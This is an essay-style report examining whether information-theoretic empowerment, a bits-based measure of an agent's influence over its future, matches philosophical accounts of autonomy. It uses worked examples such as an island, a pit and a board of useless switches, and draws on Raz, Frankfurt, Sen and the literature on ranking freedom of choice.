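# Does Information-Theoretic Empowerment Measure What Philosophers Mean by Autonomy?

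## What empowerment measures and what philosophers require of autonomy

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent can influence its own future. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Its empowerment is high if it can reliably bring about many different situations, and zero if its actions make no difference. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure as a general-purpose drive for artificial creatures, to guide them when they had no assigned task. Later researchers proposed that a robot or program could act to raise the empowerment of the human it helps, without knowing what that human wants.

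Some of these researchers link empowerment to autonomy. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) write in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* that empowerment measures, "in a way", the size of an agent's "bubble of autonomy". Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), who built assistants on the idea, claim without qualification in *AvE* that their objective "preserves the person's autonomy". Philosophers use the same word for self-government, which means running one's life by one's own motives and plans. It is far from obvious that empowerment, a quantity measured in bits, has much to do with self-government.

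An example from Du and colleagues shows the idea's appeal. A person wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could push the objects aside and let the person walk. Either might be right, depending on the circumstances, but the person remains the one who acts only in the second case. An assistant that raises the person's empowerment clears the path. It also does not need to guess which room the person is heading for, so it cannot deliver them to the wrong one.

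### From actions to bits

Computing empowerment requires a model of the situation. A state is a complete description, within the model, of the world at one moment, including where the person stands and which doors are open. An action is one of the things the agent can do next. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The model can also include chance, so that the same action in the same state can lead to different later states.

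Two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication, do the rest. Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions always find the face. A coin that always lands heads has none. In general one multiplies the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, and adds up the results. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another. Write A for the action and S′ for the later state. Then

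I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′) is the entropy of the later state and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once you know the action. If actions make no difference, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the action as a message and the world as the line that carries it. The agent sends by acting, and the later state is what arrives. Engineers describe a telephone line by its capacity, the most information it can carry on average over all the ways a sender might use it. Empowerment is the capacity of the line from actions to outcomes:

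empowerment = max I(A; S′), the maximum running over every way of choosing actions.

"Every way of choosing" means every probability distribution over the actions available in the present state. To look further ahead, A can stand for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the state n steps later. Whoever uses the measure has to choose n, which is called the horizon.

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment by the agent's influence on its own sensor reading, so influence the agent cannot perceive does not count. Later work often drops this detail. In their example, an agent on an endless grid can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log2 61, or about 5.93 bits. If there is a box nearby that the agent can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it controls the box's position as well as its own. If its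 sensors do not register the box, the figure returns to 5.93, although the agent can still push it. Du and colleagues, like most who design assistants, measure influence on the state itself, and the examples below do the same.

### Eight rooms and two buttons

Suppose a person stands in a hall with eight doors, each of which always leads to a different room. If the person is equally likely to pick each door, the uncertainty about which room they will enter is log2 8 = 3 bits. Knowing the door removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the door and the room is 3 bits. No other way of choosing gives more, because the uncertainty about which of eight rooms they will enter cannot exceed 3 bits, so the person's empowerment is 3 bits.

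The same reasoning applies to any world without chance. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states that empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. Twenty doors into the same eight rooms would still give 3 bits. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another opens on a place that a third door already reaches, so opening all four adds no empowerment over opening just the other two.

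The calculation changes when outcomes are partly random. A person has two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time. If the person presses the buttons equally often, the two lamps are equally likely to light, so the later state has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing which button was pressed leaves 0.1 × log2 10 + 0.9 × log2(1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. The difference is 0.53 bits. This is the person's empowerment, because the buttons are symmetric and pressing them equally often therefore maximizes the difference.

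That is a large loss for a fault that occurs in one press in ten, and it arises because a failure of the left button looks exactly like a success of the right one. If a faulty press left both lamps dark instead, nine presses in ten would carry their full bit and the tenth would carry nothing, for an average of 0.9 bits per press. Empowerment therefore depends on what happens when a button fails as well as on how often it fails.

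The maximum in the formula also needs care, because it is easy to mistake for a forecast. Suppose the person likes the left lamp and presses the left button nine times in ten. Their actual behaviour then carries only about 0.21 bits to the lamps. If they always press the left button, it carries none. Their empowerment is 0.53 bits throughout, because the formula scores what they could do. The even pressing that earns this figure is, in the words of Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, "a device for scoring the state". Nobody expects the person to press buttons at random. (Some assistants use effective empowerment, which leaves out the maximum and works from how the person actually behaves; *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is one work that does.)

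Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a cliff to make the same point. An agent that maximises its empowerment may prefer a state from which it could jump off the cliff, because this gives it another option. It will not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back up. If the ground near the edge is unsteady and the agent might fall by accident, maximising empowerment leads it to move away from the cliff.

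Tiomkin and colleagues found a weakness in the older formula that affects how well it describes people. The formula assumes that the agent chooses all n actions at the start and then carries them out without reacting to what happens. If a robot faces a narrow bridge with water on both sides and a gusting wind, nearly every such sequence of more than a few actions ends in the water. The formula therefore gives the bridge a low score, even though wide open ground lies on the other side, and a robot guided by that score stays where it is. Tiomkin and colleagues let each action depend on what the agent has seen so far. The robot can then correct its course, and the score rises steadily across the bridge. In a world without chance, such as the hall with eight doors, both versions give the same score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow for feedback. People see and adjust as they act, so these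 versions model them better, and anyone who wants to defend the link between empowerment and autonomy should prefer them.

Neither version takes account of an agent's goals, wishes or history. Klyubin and colleagues left these out deliberately, because they wanted a measure that did not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, intend it to cover the money in a bank account, the social status of a chimpanzee and the sugar around a bacterium. A formula that applies to bacteria cannot depend on what an agent wants out of life. So the eight rooms give 3 bits whether the person wants to enter all of them or none. If the wires are swapped so that each button usually lights the opposite lamp, the person still has 0.53 bits.

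Empowerment also leaves out a person's past. Two people in the same state with the same available actions get the same score, whatever brought them there. A modeller could include the past in the state, for example by recording that one of them has made a promise, but the record would change the score only if it changed what that person's actions can bring about. Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), object in particular to the omission of goals. Their measure, goal-attainment power, adds up how likely a person is to attain each goal they might have.

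### Four conditions of autonomy

The people who devised empowerment did not start from philosophical accounts of autonomy. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) describes Salge and Polani as working from the bottom up instead of from philosophical definitions of how machines should behave. Du and colleagues distinguish types of autonomy, including personal and moral, and leave the question of how their method affects each to philosophy, sociology and psychology.

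Philosophers agree on a rough outline of autonomy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines it as the ability to decide how one's own life goes, acting from one's own motives and free of control by others. *Defending the Coherence and Practicability of Autonomy Through a Multi-Level Analytical Approach* (Robertson, 2018) starts from a similar understanding of autonomy as deciding or discovering for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Definitions like these combine several requirements, including worthwhile options, endorsement, self-government over time, and independence. These four are worth separating because a machine could serve one and damage another.

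Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) argues that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to stay alive. The man can choose whether to eat now or a little later, when to sleep, and whether to scratch his left ear, but Raz holds that he has no autonomy worth speaking of because all his choices are trivial. In a second example, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Her choices are momentous, but all of them are about staying alive. For Raz, an adequate range must include both large and small matters, real variety, and more than one good option, so a choice between one decent course and several evil ones does not qualify.

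The condition of endorsement requires that a person approve of the motives they act on. It goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on his own desire but against his will. Frankfurt calls a wish about which desire should move one to act a second-order volition, and he thinks that having such volitions is what makes someone a person. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them, or try to change them, in light of higher-order preferences and values.

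AI research also uses the word "empowerment" for something close to endorsement, which is quite different from the quantity measured in bits. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats alignment with one's own values as central to "situational empowerment". In one of its examples, a user may have all the facts right about an area of forest and still, under pressure they do not notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. That user has lost situational empowerment. But the capacity of the channel from their actions to later states, which is empowerment in Klyubin's sense, may not have changed.

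The condition of self-government over time comes from Michael Bratman's work on planning. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that intentions are more than strong desires. Someone who decides in March to spend the summer working on a farm stops weighing whether to go and starts working out which train to take and who will feed the cat. Such plans are partial at first, and people fill them in as they go. They are also stable, because a sensible person does not keep reconsidering them without a reason. In later essays, Bratman connects self-government with plans and policies because they tie a person's conduct together over months and years. Someone who could never settle on a decision would lack this kind of self-government, even with excellent options and motives they fully approved of.

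Raz's independence condition requires that an autonomous person be free from coercion and manipulation by others. Coercion takes options away by threat. Manipulation can leave every option in place and distort how a person chooses, so counting options will not reveal it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit goes further, arguing that freedom depends on whether someone else has the power to interfere with your choices at their own discretion, even if they never use it. Pettit writes about political freedom more than personal autonomy, but his worry easily applies to a person whose options depend on the goodwill of whoever provides them.

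Philosophers dispute which of these conditions are necessary. Dworkin allows that someone who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army need not be less autonomous for it, so on his view endorsement can make up for much lost independence and choice. Many liberals think Raz's demand for good options is too strong, because it builds a view of what is valuable into the account of who governs their own life. John Christman and others think Frankfurt requires too little, because a person could come to endorse their desires through brainwashing, so one also has to ask how the endorsement came about. Robertson defends a theory with several factors at several levels against the charge that such a theory cannot be coherent.

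This report therefore uses the four conditions as a checklist, without claiming that a person must fully meet all of them. If raising someone's empowerment weakens one of these conditions, that is evidence against the link between empowerment and autonomy. The evidence is stronger if most accounts would consider this a loss of autonomy, as they would with manipulation, and weaker if only one school would.

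### Three claims to keep apart

The remark about a "bubble of autonomy" could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim that empowerment measures autonomy could mean that the two are identical. Tiomkin and colleagues seem not to go that far, since they qualify their claim with "in a way". Du and colleagues come closer by promising that their objective preserves autonomy, which we could rely on only if autonomy never fell while empowerment rose. A single clear case where the two differ would refute the claim that they are identical, and there is good reason to expect such cases because empowerment leaves out goals and wishes.

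A more modest reading is that empowerment is one ingredient of autonomy, which is hard to deny in some form. People whose actions change nothing can't carry out any plan, however firmly they stand behind it, and Raz's condition of worthwhile options presupposes that people can get to those options. Salge and colleagues point out that nearly everyone would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison, and wealth, health and freedom do all widen what a person can bring about. But autonomy could require some influence without growing with every additional bit of it. Being able to reach a ninth room might matter a great deal to someone who has been looking for it, while being able to reach a thousandth might matter to no one. It is also unclear whether channel capacity, which ignores a person's goals, is the right way to measure the influence that autonomy needs.

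Finally, empowerment might differ from autonomy but rise and fall with it closely enough to serve as a proxy for guiding a machine. This is closest to what the measure's inventors have in mind. In their 2013 overview, Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. They advise keeping one's options open only when all else is equal. Salge and Polani call their proposal for robots a heuristic and say it is not a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also note that it fails with environmental laws, which limit what people may do now in order to prevent damage later. An assistant with a short horizon would take account of the limit but not the damage. A longer horizon would help in principle, but the computation grows steeply with the number of steps.

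A few counterexamples don't necessarily rule out empowerment as a proxy for autonomy. It matters more how often the two diverge in the situations people are really in, and most of all whether they diverge when an assistant tries to increase empowerment. An assistant that maximises a score will seek out the situations where the score is highest, including any where it is high for reasons unrelated to whether the person runs their own life.

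## Menus of bad options: ranking freedom by the number of choices

A tyrant lets a prisoner choose between blindness, exile and ten more years in a cell. A graduate chooses between careers in medicine, law and music, and would be happy in any of them. If both are sure to get what they pick, each can bring about three different states and so has log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. But hardly anyone would say that the two are equally well placed to run their own lives.

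Economists encountered this difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice, fifteen years before Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment. Their results apply to empowerment because, in a deterministic world, it ranks situations by the number of available options, as the economists' simplest rule does.

### Three axioms and a head count

In economics, an opportunity set, or menu, is the set of things a person can choose from. Economists usually value a menu by its best item. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows what this leaves out with the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. By this method, Jill is no better off choosing engineering from a wide range of good careers than if engineering were the only career open to her.

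Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to rank menus by the freedom they offer, regardless of the chooser's preferences. They proposed three axioms. Under the no-choice axiom, all menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because none of them offers any choice. Under the expansion axiom, a menu of two different items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. Under the independence axiom, adding the same new item to two menus never changes how they rank against each other. Pattanaik and Xu also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so if menu A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. They proved that the only ranking that meets these conditions orders menus by the number of items on them.

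*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the full proof, and its main idea applies to the prisoner and the graduate. Suppose medicine replaces blindness on the prisoner's menu. A menu of blindness alone ties with a menu of medicine alone by the no-choice axiom. By independence, the two menus still tie when exile and then prison are added to both, so the replacement leaves the prisoner's freedom unchanged. The same argument allows law to replace exile and music to replace prison. By transitivity, the prisoner's original menu ties with the graduate's.

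Suppose the tyrant then adds a fourth item, the loss of a hand. By the expansion axiom, a choice between blindness and the loss of a hand offers more freedom than blindness alone. Adding exile and prison to both menus preserves that order, so the four-item menu offers more freedom than the prisoner's original one. Because the original menu ties with the graduate's, the prisoner now has more freedom than the graduate.

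Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this result. They called counting options "naive" in their own summary, and later debate has been about which axiom to give up. Foster tested the axioms by weakening them. If they require only that an extra item never reduce freedom, they also allow a ranking on which all menus tie. If the independence axiom covers adding items but not removing them, the axioms allow rules that count items up to some limit and ignore the rest. Such a limit might appeal to someone who thinks people need enough options and no more. But all these rules still rank the prisoner and the graduate equally, and Foster attributes the theorem's result to the no-choice axiom.

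### The same ranking in bits

In a world without chance, such as the hall with eight doors, a person who can reach n different states has log2 n bits of empowerment. In a ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, an agent can reach 11 cells in five steps from the most cramped cell and 46 from the best one, so its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

The logarithm rises with n, so empowerment and the counting rule rank any two such situations the same way. Empowerment therefore satisfies all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms in a world without chance, provided each option leads to a different state. In particular, it satisfies the no-choice axiom because a person with only one possible future has log2 1 = 0 bits of empowerment, whether that future is life in a palace or in a prison cell.

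The two measures do differ in how much each extra option adds. A second option adds one bit of empowerment, while a hundred-and-first adds about 0.014 bits. This matters when an assistant takes risks on someone's behalf. Three certain options give 1.58 bits, while a coin toss between one option and eight gives 1.5 bits on average. An assistant that maximises average empowerment would therefore choose the certain three, although the gamble yields 4.5 options on average.

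Counting and empowerment also disagree when outcomes are uncertain. As Foster notes, critics have pointed out that the theorem assumes people always get exactly what they pick. Suppose each of three buttons lights its own lamp 60% of the time and each of the other two lamps 20% of the time. Counting the buttons ranks this panel above one with two reliable buttons. Empowerment is the better measure of control here, since it gives the three faulty buttons 0.21 bits and the two reliable ones 1 bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also favors reliable choices, arguing that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses.

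Finally, empowerment counts outcomes as one if the model does not distinguish between them, whereas Pattanaik and Xu's rule counts every item on the list. They conceded that their independence axiom ignores how similar the items are. Empowerment corrects this only for outcomes that the modeller has treated as identical, so the score depends heavily on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. But none of these differences concerns whether an outcome is worth having, so the prisoner's three certain punishments still score as high as the graduate's three careers.

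### Sen's menus and Raz's island

In 1990, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to ranking freedom by the number of choices, using a pair of menus much like the prisoner's and the graduate's. The chooser finds the three options on one menu bad, awful and gruesome respectively, and those on the other good, excellent and superb. Sen thought it odd to call the person equally free in both cases.

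Sen also attacked the no-choice axiom with an example that Barberà and colleagues quote. He wants to walk the short distance home from the office. In one case he is only allowed to hop home on one leg, and in the other he is only allowed to walk. Sen thinks it absurd to say that he has as much "effective freedom" when he must hop. The example also counts against the expansion axiom, since someone who is already allowed to walk home gains hardly any freedom from being allowed to hop.

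One repair is to give better options more weight. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares a life with good food and basic liberties to a life of starvation under severe restrictions, and argues that the two should not count as equally free even when each is the only option on its menu. In one ranking she studies, each option has a positive weight and a menu's freedom is the sum of its weights. This ranking satisfies the expansion and independence axioms but not the no-choice axiom. It also handles the prisoner and the graduate correctly if the careers weigh more than the punishments. But because even terrible options have positive weight, enough of them will outweigh any menu. If each punishment counts for 1 and each career for 10, a menu of thirty-one punishments ranks as freer than a menu of three careers.

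Rewarding variety doesn't solve the problem either, because a person could have a varied set of options that are all miserable. Klemisch-Ahlert also considers a ranking in which a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the range of the existing ones. A wage of £2 a day would add nothing to a choice between £1 and £3. However, this ranking does not change if every option shifts by the same amount, so a choice between £1 and £3 a day offers the same freedom as a choice between £101 and £103.

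Raz's woman on the island spends her life escaping the animal. This takes all her strength, ingenuity and will, and she never has a chance to think about anything else. According to *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000), Raz holds that autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. The woman's mind is sharp and no other person controls her, so she lacks only an adequate range of options. Discovering another good place to hide would give her one more option, but it would not make her autonomous.

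In a toy model, she can reach eight hiding places on the island by evening, each by a route that never fails. Each route ends in a different state, so her empowerment is log2 8 = 3 bits. On the mainland she could become a farmer, a teacher, a fisherwoman or a boatbuilder, and would be glad to lead any of these four lives. Her empowerment there is log2 4 = 2 bits. An assistant that chose between the two places to maximise her empowerment would leave her on the island with the animal.

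A defender of empowerment could fairly object that these numbers depend on giving the mainland only four states. A realistic model would have far more, because the woman could do many things there besides hide, and empowerment would probably be higher on the mainland in most realistic models. But it would be higher because the mainland had more states, and adding enough hiding places to the model would reverse the ranking again.

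A better reply is that the animal might catch her. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a model should treat all of an agent's actions as having the same effect once a predator has eaten it, so that its empowerment falls to zero. Suppose each attempt to escape fails with probability p, and death is the same state whichever route she took. Her empowerment is then 3(1 − p) bits, which is less than the mainland's 2 bits only if p is greater than one third. If the animal catches her one time in ten, she still has 2.7 bits, so the island still ranks above the mainland.

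A longer horizon makes the danger count for more. If she has to flee once a day, with a 10% risk each time, and can get from any hiding place to any other, her chance of surviving four days is about 66%. Four-day empowerment on the island is then about 1.97 bits, just below the mainland's 2 bits, if that score stays the same. With a three-day horizon, the island still scores higher, at 2.19 bits. So an assistant that looks far enough ahead will get her off the island if she is likely to die there. But if she is so skilful that the animal never catches her, she keeps her 3 bits at every horizon, even though she spends her whole life running away. Raz's objection is about that life, so it would hold even if she were certain to survive.

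Assistants more often add options than move people between fixed situations, but adding options can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an assistant on the island has time for one job. It could dig eight more hiding places, which would give her sixteen states and 4 bits. It could instead build a boat, which would add the four mainland lives to her eight hiding places, for twelve states and 3.58 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would dig the hiding places.

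### What a defender of empowerment can borrow

Defenders of freedom of choice have answered Sen in several ways. In 1996, the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed measuring freedom by entropy, so that a person is freer the less certain it is which option they will choose. This seems to support empowerment as a measure of freedom. In a world without chance, where each of n options leads to a different state, the entropy of a person's choices is at most log2 n, so empowerment is the highest value that Suppes's measure could take. Permission to hop home also adds nothing to his measure if the person is certain to walk.

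But measuring freedom by entropy makes the problem of dreadful menus worse. If the prisoner is equally likely to choose each punishment, the choice has 1.58 bits of entropy. If the graduate has a 90% chance of choosing medicine and a 5% chance of choosing each of the others, the choice has only 0.57 bits. The woman on the island has good reason to behave unpredictably, because an animal that learned her habits would catch her. If she is equally likely to choose each of her eight hiding places, she scores the full 3 bits. Suppes's measure thus gives empowerment a respected counterpart in the literature on freedom, but it does not answer Sen or Raz.

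Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) offers a more promising reply. Carter argues that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things one is free to do, partly because people don't know in advance which options will matter, and partly because agency requires that a person could have done otherwise. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, cites Carter among those who think that being able to refuse an option is a precondition of agency. Carter can therefore separate how much freedom a person has from how good their options are, and say that the prisoner and the graduate are equally free but the graduate's freedoms are worth more.

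If this is right, Sen's example does not refute counting as a measure of freedom. A defender of empowerment could borrow the argument to say that bits measure how much freedom a person has. But this defence leaves the worth of the options out of the measure, and autonomy depends partly on that worth. The defence also doesn't justify maximising the measure alone. Carter thinks that freedom is valuable in itself, which is compatible with thinking that an assistant should sometimes give up a little freedom to gain something better, such as a boat. And the prisoner's power to say no is limited, since refusing any one punishment means accepting another.

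The economist David Kreps gave a reason to value options even if freedom is not good in itself. In his 1979 article "A Representation Theorem for 'Preference for Flexibility'", a person chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If you book a restaurant for next month, you may prefer fish today but still want a place that also serves meat, in case your tastes change. Kreps described conditions under which a person ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes, found the best item on the menu for each taste, and added up how much they would value those items. One condition is that adding items never makes a menu worse. Another is that if adding certain items doesn't improve a menu, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't either.

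Kenneth Arrow later attached probabilities to the possible tastes. Foster points out that this approach can lead back to ranking menus by size if every possible order of preference is equally likely. Nothing then distinguishes the options in advance, so only their number affects how good the best one is likely to be. For example, if each option's value is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of four options is worth 0.8 on average and the best of eight about 0.89.

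This is the best argument for empowerment in the literature on menus. An assistant that knows nothing about what a person wants, or will want, does well to give them more options. The argument weakens as soon as the assistant knows something about the person's tastes. Nobody knows whether the woman on the island would rather farm or teach, but on any plausible guess about her tastes she would prefer all four mainland lives to every hiding place. Kreps's sum then favours the mainland, however many hiding places the island has. Kreps is also writing about people who don't know what they themselves will want, and their uncertainty can differ from the assistant's. Once a person has made up their mind, extra options are worth much less to them, even if an assistant that has not learned of the decision is as uncertain as before.

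In 1998, Pattanaik and Xu revised their approach to include the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position, an idea Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had introduced in 1982. Barberà and colleagues describe two very different rules that Pattanaik and Xu built on it. One counts an item only if some reasonable person would choose it from that menu, so hopping home adds nothing to a menu that includes walking. But reasonable people could disagree about whether blindness, exile or prison is the least bad, so all three still count, and the prisoner still ties with the graduate. Worse, if the tyrant adds a full pardon to the menu, the prisoner's score falls from three to one because every reasonable person would choose the pardon, so an assistant that maximised this score would keep the pardon off the menu.

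Sugden sees some sense in a result like this. If choice is valuable because it exercises our judgement, a hard choice may offer more of that value than one with an obvious answer. But the result is no use for deciding how to help a prisoner.

The other rule compares two menus. It strikes out an item if every reasonable person would prefer something on the other menu, then counts the remaining items that some reasonable person would choose. It removes every punishment, because any reasonable person would prefer one of the careers, so the graduate's menu wins three to nothing. The four mainland lives likewise beat the eight hiding places four to nothing, and would do so even if there were eight hundred hiding places. The rule therefore answers both Sen's and Raz's objections.

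It does so by giving up the no-choice axiom, since it ranks a menu with only walking above a menu with only hopping. Jones and Sugden had already proved that the axiom is inconsistent with the assumption that adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything on the menu, and otherwise changes nothing. Under that assumption, a menu of walking and hopping offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone. Walking alone must then offer more freedom than hopping alone, but the axiom says they offer the same. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* derives a similar contradiction even under the weaker assumption that an extra option never reduces the value of a person's freedom of choice.

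This approach has to specify which preferences are reasonable, and Costella, reviewing the attempts, finds no agreed general definition. Deriving reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values requires knowledge that is hard to get and that even the person may lack. Using people's actual preferences instead raises another problem. In Costella's example, Bob wants to be a doctor rather than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If freedom depends on having the option one likes best, Bob is as free as he was before. An assistant that scored his options this way could raise his score by changing his mind. Costella argues that actual preferences can still be useful if they help identify the options through which people can express themselves.

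Filtering out bad options can also go too far. Raz holds that bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy, but *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. For instance, someone who could never have broken a promise has had little chance to be trustworthy. An assistant that removed every option a reasonable person would reject might leave people with pleasant choices but little responsibility for them.

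These disputes matter little in the case of the woman on the island. An assistant can know that she would rather not be hunted without having a theory of reasonable preferences or any idea whether she would rather farm or teach. Knowing this would be enough for it to build the boat, but it could not learn this from her empowerment.

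## A board of useless switches: options that matter to no goal

The hiding places on the island were options that nobody would want to need. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case in which the extra options are harmless but useless, and an assistant that maximises empowerment still makes the wrong choice.

A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to get into one of them, but the assistant does not know which. The hub also has a board of seven switches that control nothing. The person has three steps. At each step they can head for a room, flip one switch or wait, and once they enter a room they stay there. The assistant can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or free the switches and lock the doors.

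Nothing here happens by chance, so each arrangement's score is the logarithm of the number of results the person can bring about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, meaning everything that happens from the first step to the last. If the switches are free, each step has eight possible results, because the person can flip any one of the seven switches or leave the board as it is. Walking up to a locked door changes nothing, so it has the same result as waiting. Over three steps that gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, and log2 512 = 9 bits.

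If the doors are unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, which makes twelve histories. They can also stay in the hub throughout, so there are thirteen histories in total and the score is log2 13, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore locks all four doors, and the person can use only the switches.

Most designers of assistants count only the final state, which leads to the same choice. Three flips can leave at most three switches on, which allows 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 patterns, or 6 bits. With the doors unlocked, the person ends up in the hub or in one of four rooms, which gives five outcomes, or 2.32 bits.

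A longer horizon helped in the case of the woman on the island because it made the danger count for more. With the board of switches, it makes the problem worse when whole histories count. Each further step adds 3 bits to the switches' score, so after ten steps they score 30 bits against 5.36 for the doors. Even a board with only two useless switches outscores the doors after three steps, with 27 possible histories.

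The assistant in this example must choose between freeing the switches and unlocking the doors. As a defender of empowerment can point out, if it could do both, maximising empowerment would lead it to do so, because the person would then have more possible histories than under either arrangement alone. But assistants often do have to choose, because their time and screen space are limited. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also argue that the imbalance in their model is typical. People care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies, so a detailed model will contain far more differences than there are goals. An assistant looking for an easy way to add bits will often find it among the differences that nobody cares about.

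### Traffic lights and a pack of cards

Philosophers had the same argument about political freedom. In his 1958 lecture, introduced in the European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023), Berlin thought there were good reasons to call the average subject of the King of Sweden much freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania. Charles Taylor, in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979, online 2012), imagined an apologist who defends Albania by counting restricted acts.

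We can't compare how free two countries are without judging which restrictions are significant, and a bare count of blocked actions leaves that judgement out. Taylor illustrates this with an apologist for Albania, which had banned religion. The apologist points out that Albania's capital probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Only a minority of Londoners worship in public, and most of those do so once a week, whereas nearly all Londoners have to stop at red lights every day. Traffic lights in Britain therefore block more actions than the ban on worship does in Albania, so the apologist concludes that Albania is the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, and thought everyone could see why. Religion is central to many people's lives, while a wait at a red light hardly counts as a loss of freedom.

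Taylor objected more broadly to the view that freedom depends on how many possibilities are open to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that he called this an opportunity concept and contrasted it with an exercise concept, on which being free means actually directing one's own life. Empowerment is an opportunity concept because it measures what a person could do, while self-government is much closer to an exercise concept.

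Raz's man in the pit is the extreme case of insignificant options. If a model records whether he eats, sleeps or scratches his ear as three separate yes-or-no choices, he can reach eight states and has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as the person in the hall with eight doors. But however many small choices he has, he has none of what Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, calls "significant life options".

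His score is easy to raise. If someone throws a pack of cards down to him and the model includes their order, then given enough time he can arrange them in any order he likes, which is worth about 226 bits. If the assistant could instead pull him out of the pit, and the model represented his life afterwards as one of a million possibilities, that would be worth about 20 bits.

As with the island, a defender can reply that the model describes the rest of the world too coarsely. With the same detail everywhere, the man would score far higher outside the pit, so the reply is a good one here. If one person can do everything another can do and more, counting options ranks them correctly, and nobody has to judge which options matter. But the switches and the doors each offer something the other lacks, as do London and Albania, so those comparisons depend on how much each option matters.

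### Who decides what counts as a state

In the switch board model, the state records the position of every switch. If the modeller leaves out the switches because they control nothing, flipping them changes nothing in the model. Freeing the switches and locking the doors then scores 0 bits, while unlocking the doors still scores 3.70, so the assistant correctly unlocks the doors. A modeller who keeps the switches can get the same result by describing the rooms more finely. If the model records which of 43 spots in a room the person steps onto, and the person can choose the spot, the doors offer 517 histories, slightly more than the switches' 512.

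Neither change affects the person's life. Whoever defines the state chooses which differences to record, and that choice largely determines which form of help scores highest. Klyubin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring influence on the agent's own sensors, but a person in the hub can see the switches, so flipping them still counts as influence.

This weakens the claim that an assistant can help people without guessing what they want. The assistant need not guess which room the person wants, but someone has already guessed that rooms matter and dust doesn't, though that is a much safer guess. Garnett argues in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* that a similar judgement, about how varied a person's options are, rests on interests nearly everyone shares. A choice between becoming a baseball pitcher and becoming a poet seems wider than a choice between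 two positions on the baseball field. It would not seem wider if we classified jobs by their first letter, which would group pitchers with poets, but nobody has a use for that classification. Two people can also agree that one set of options is more varied than another and still disagree sharply about which set is better.

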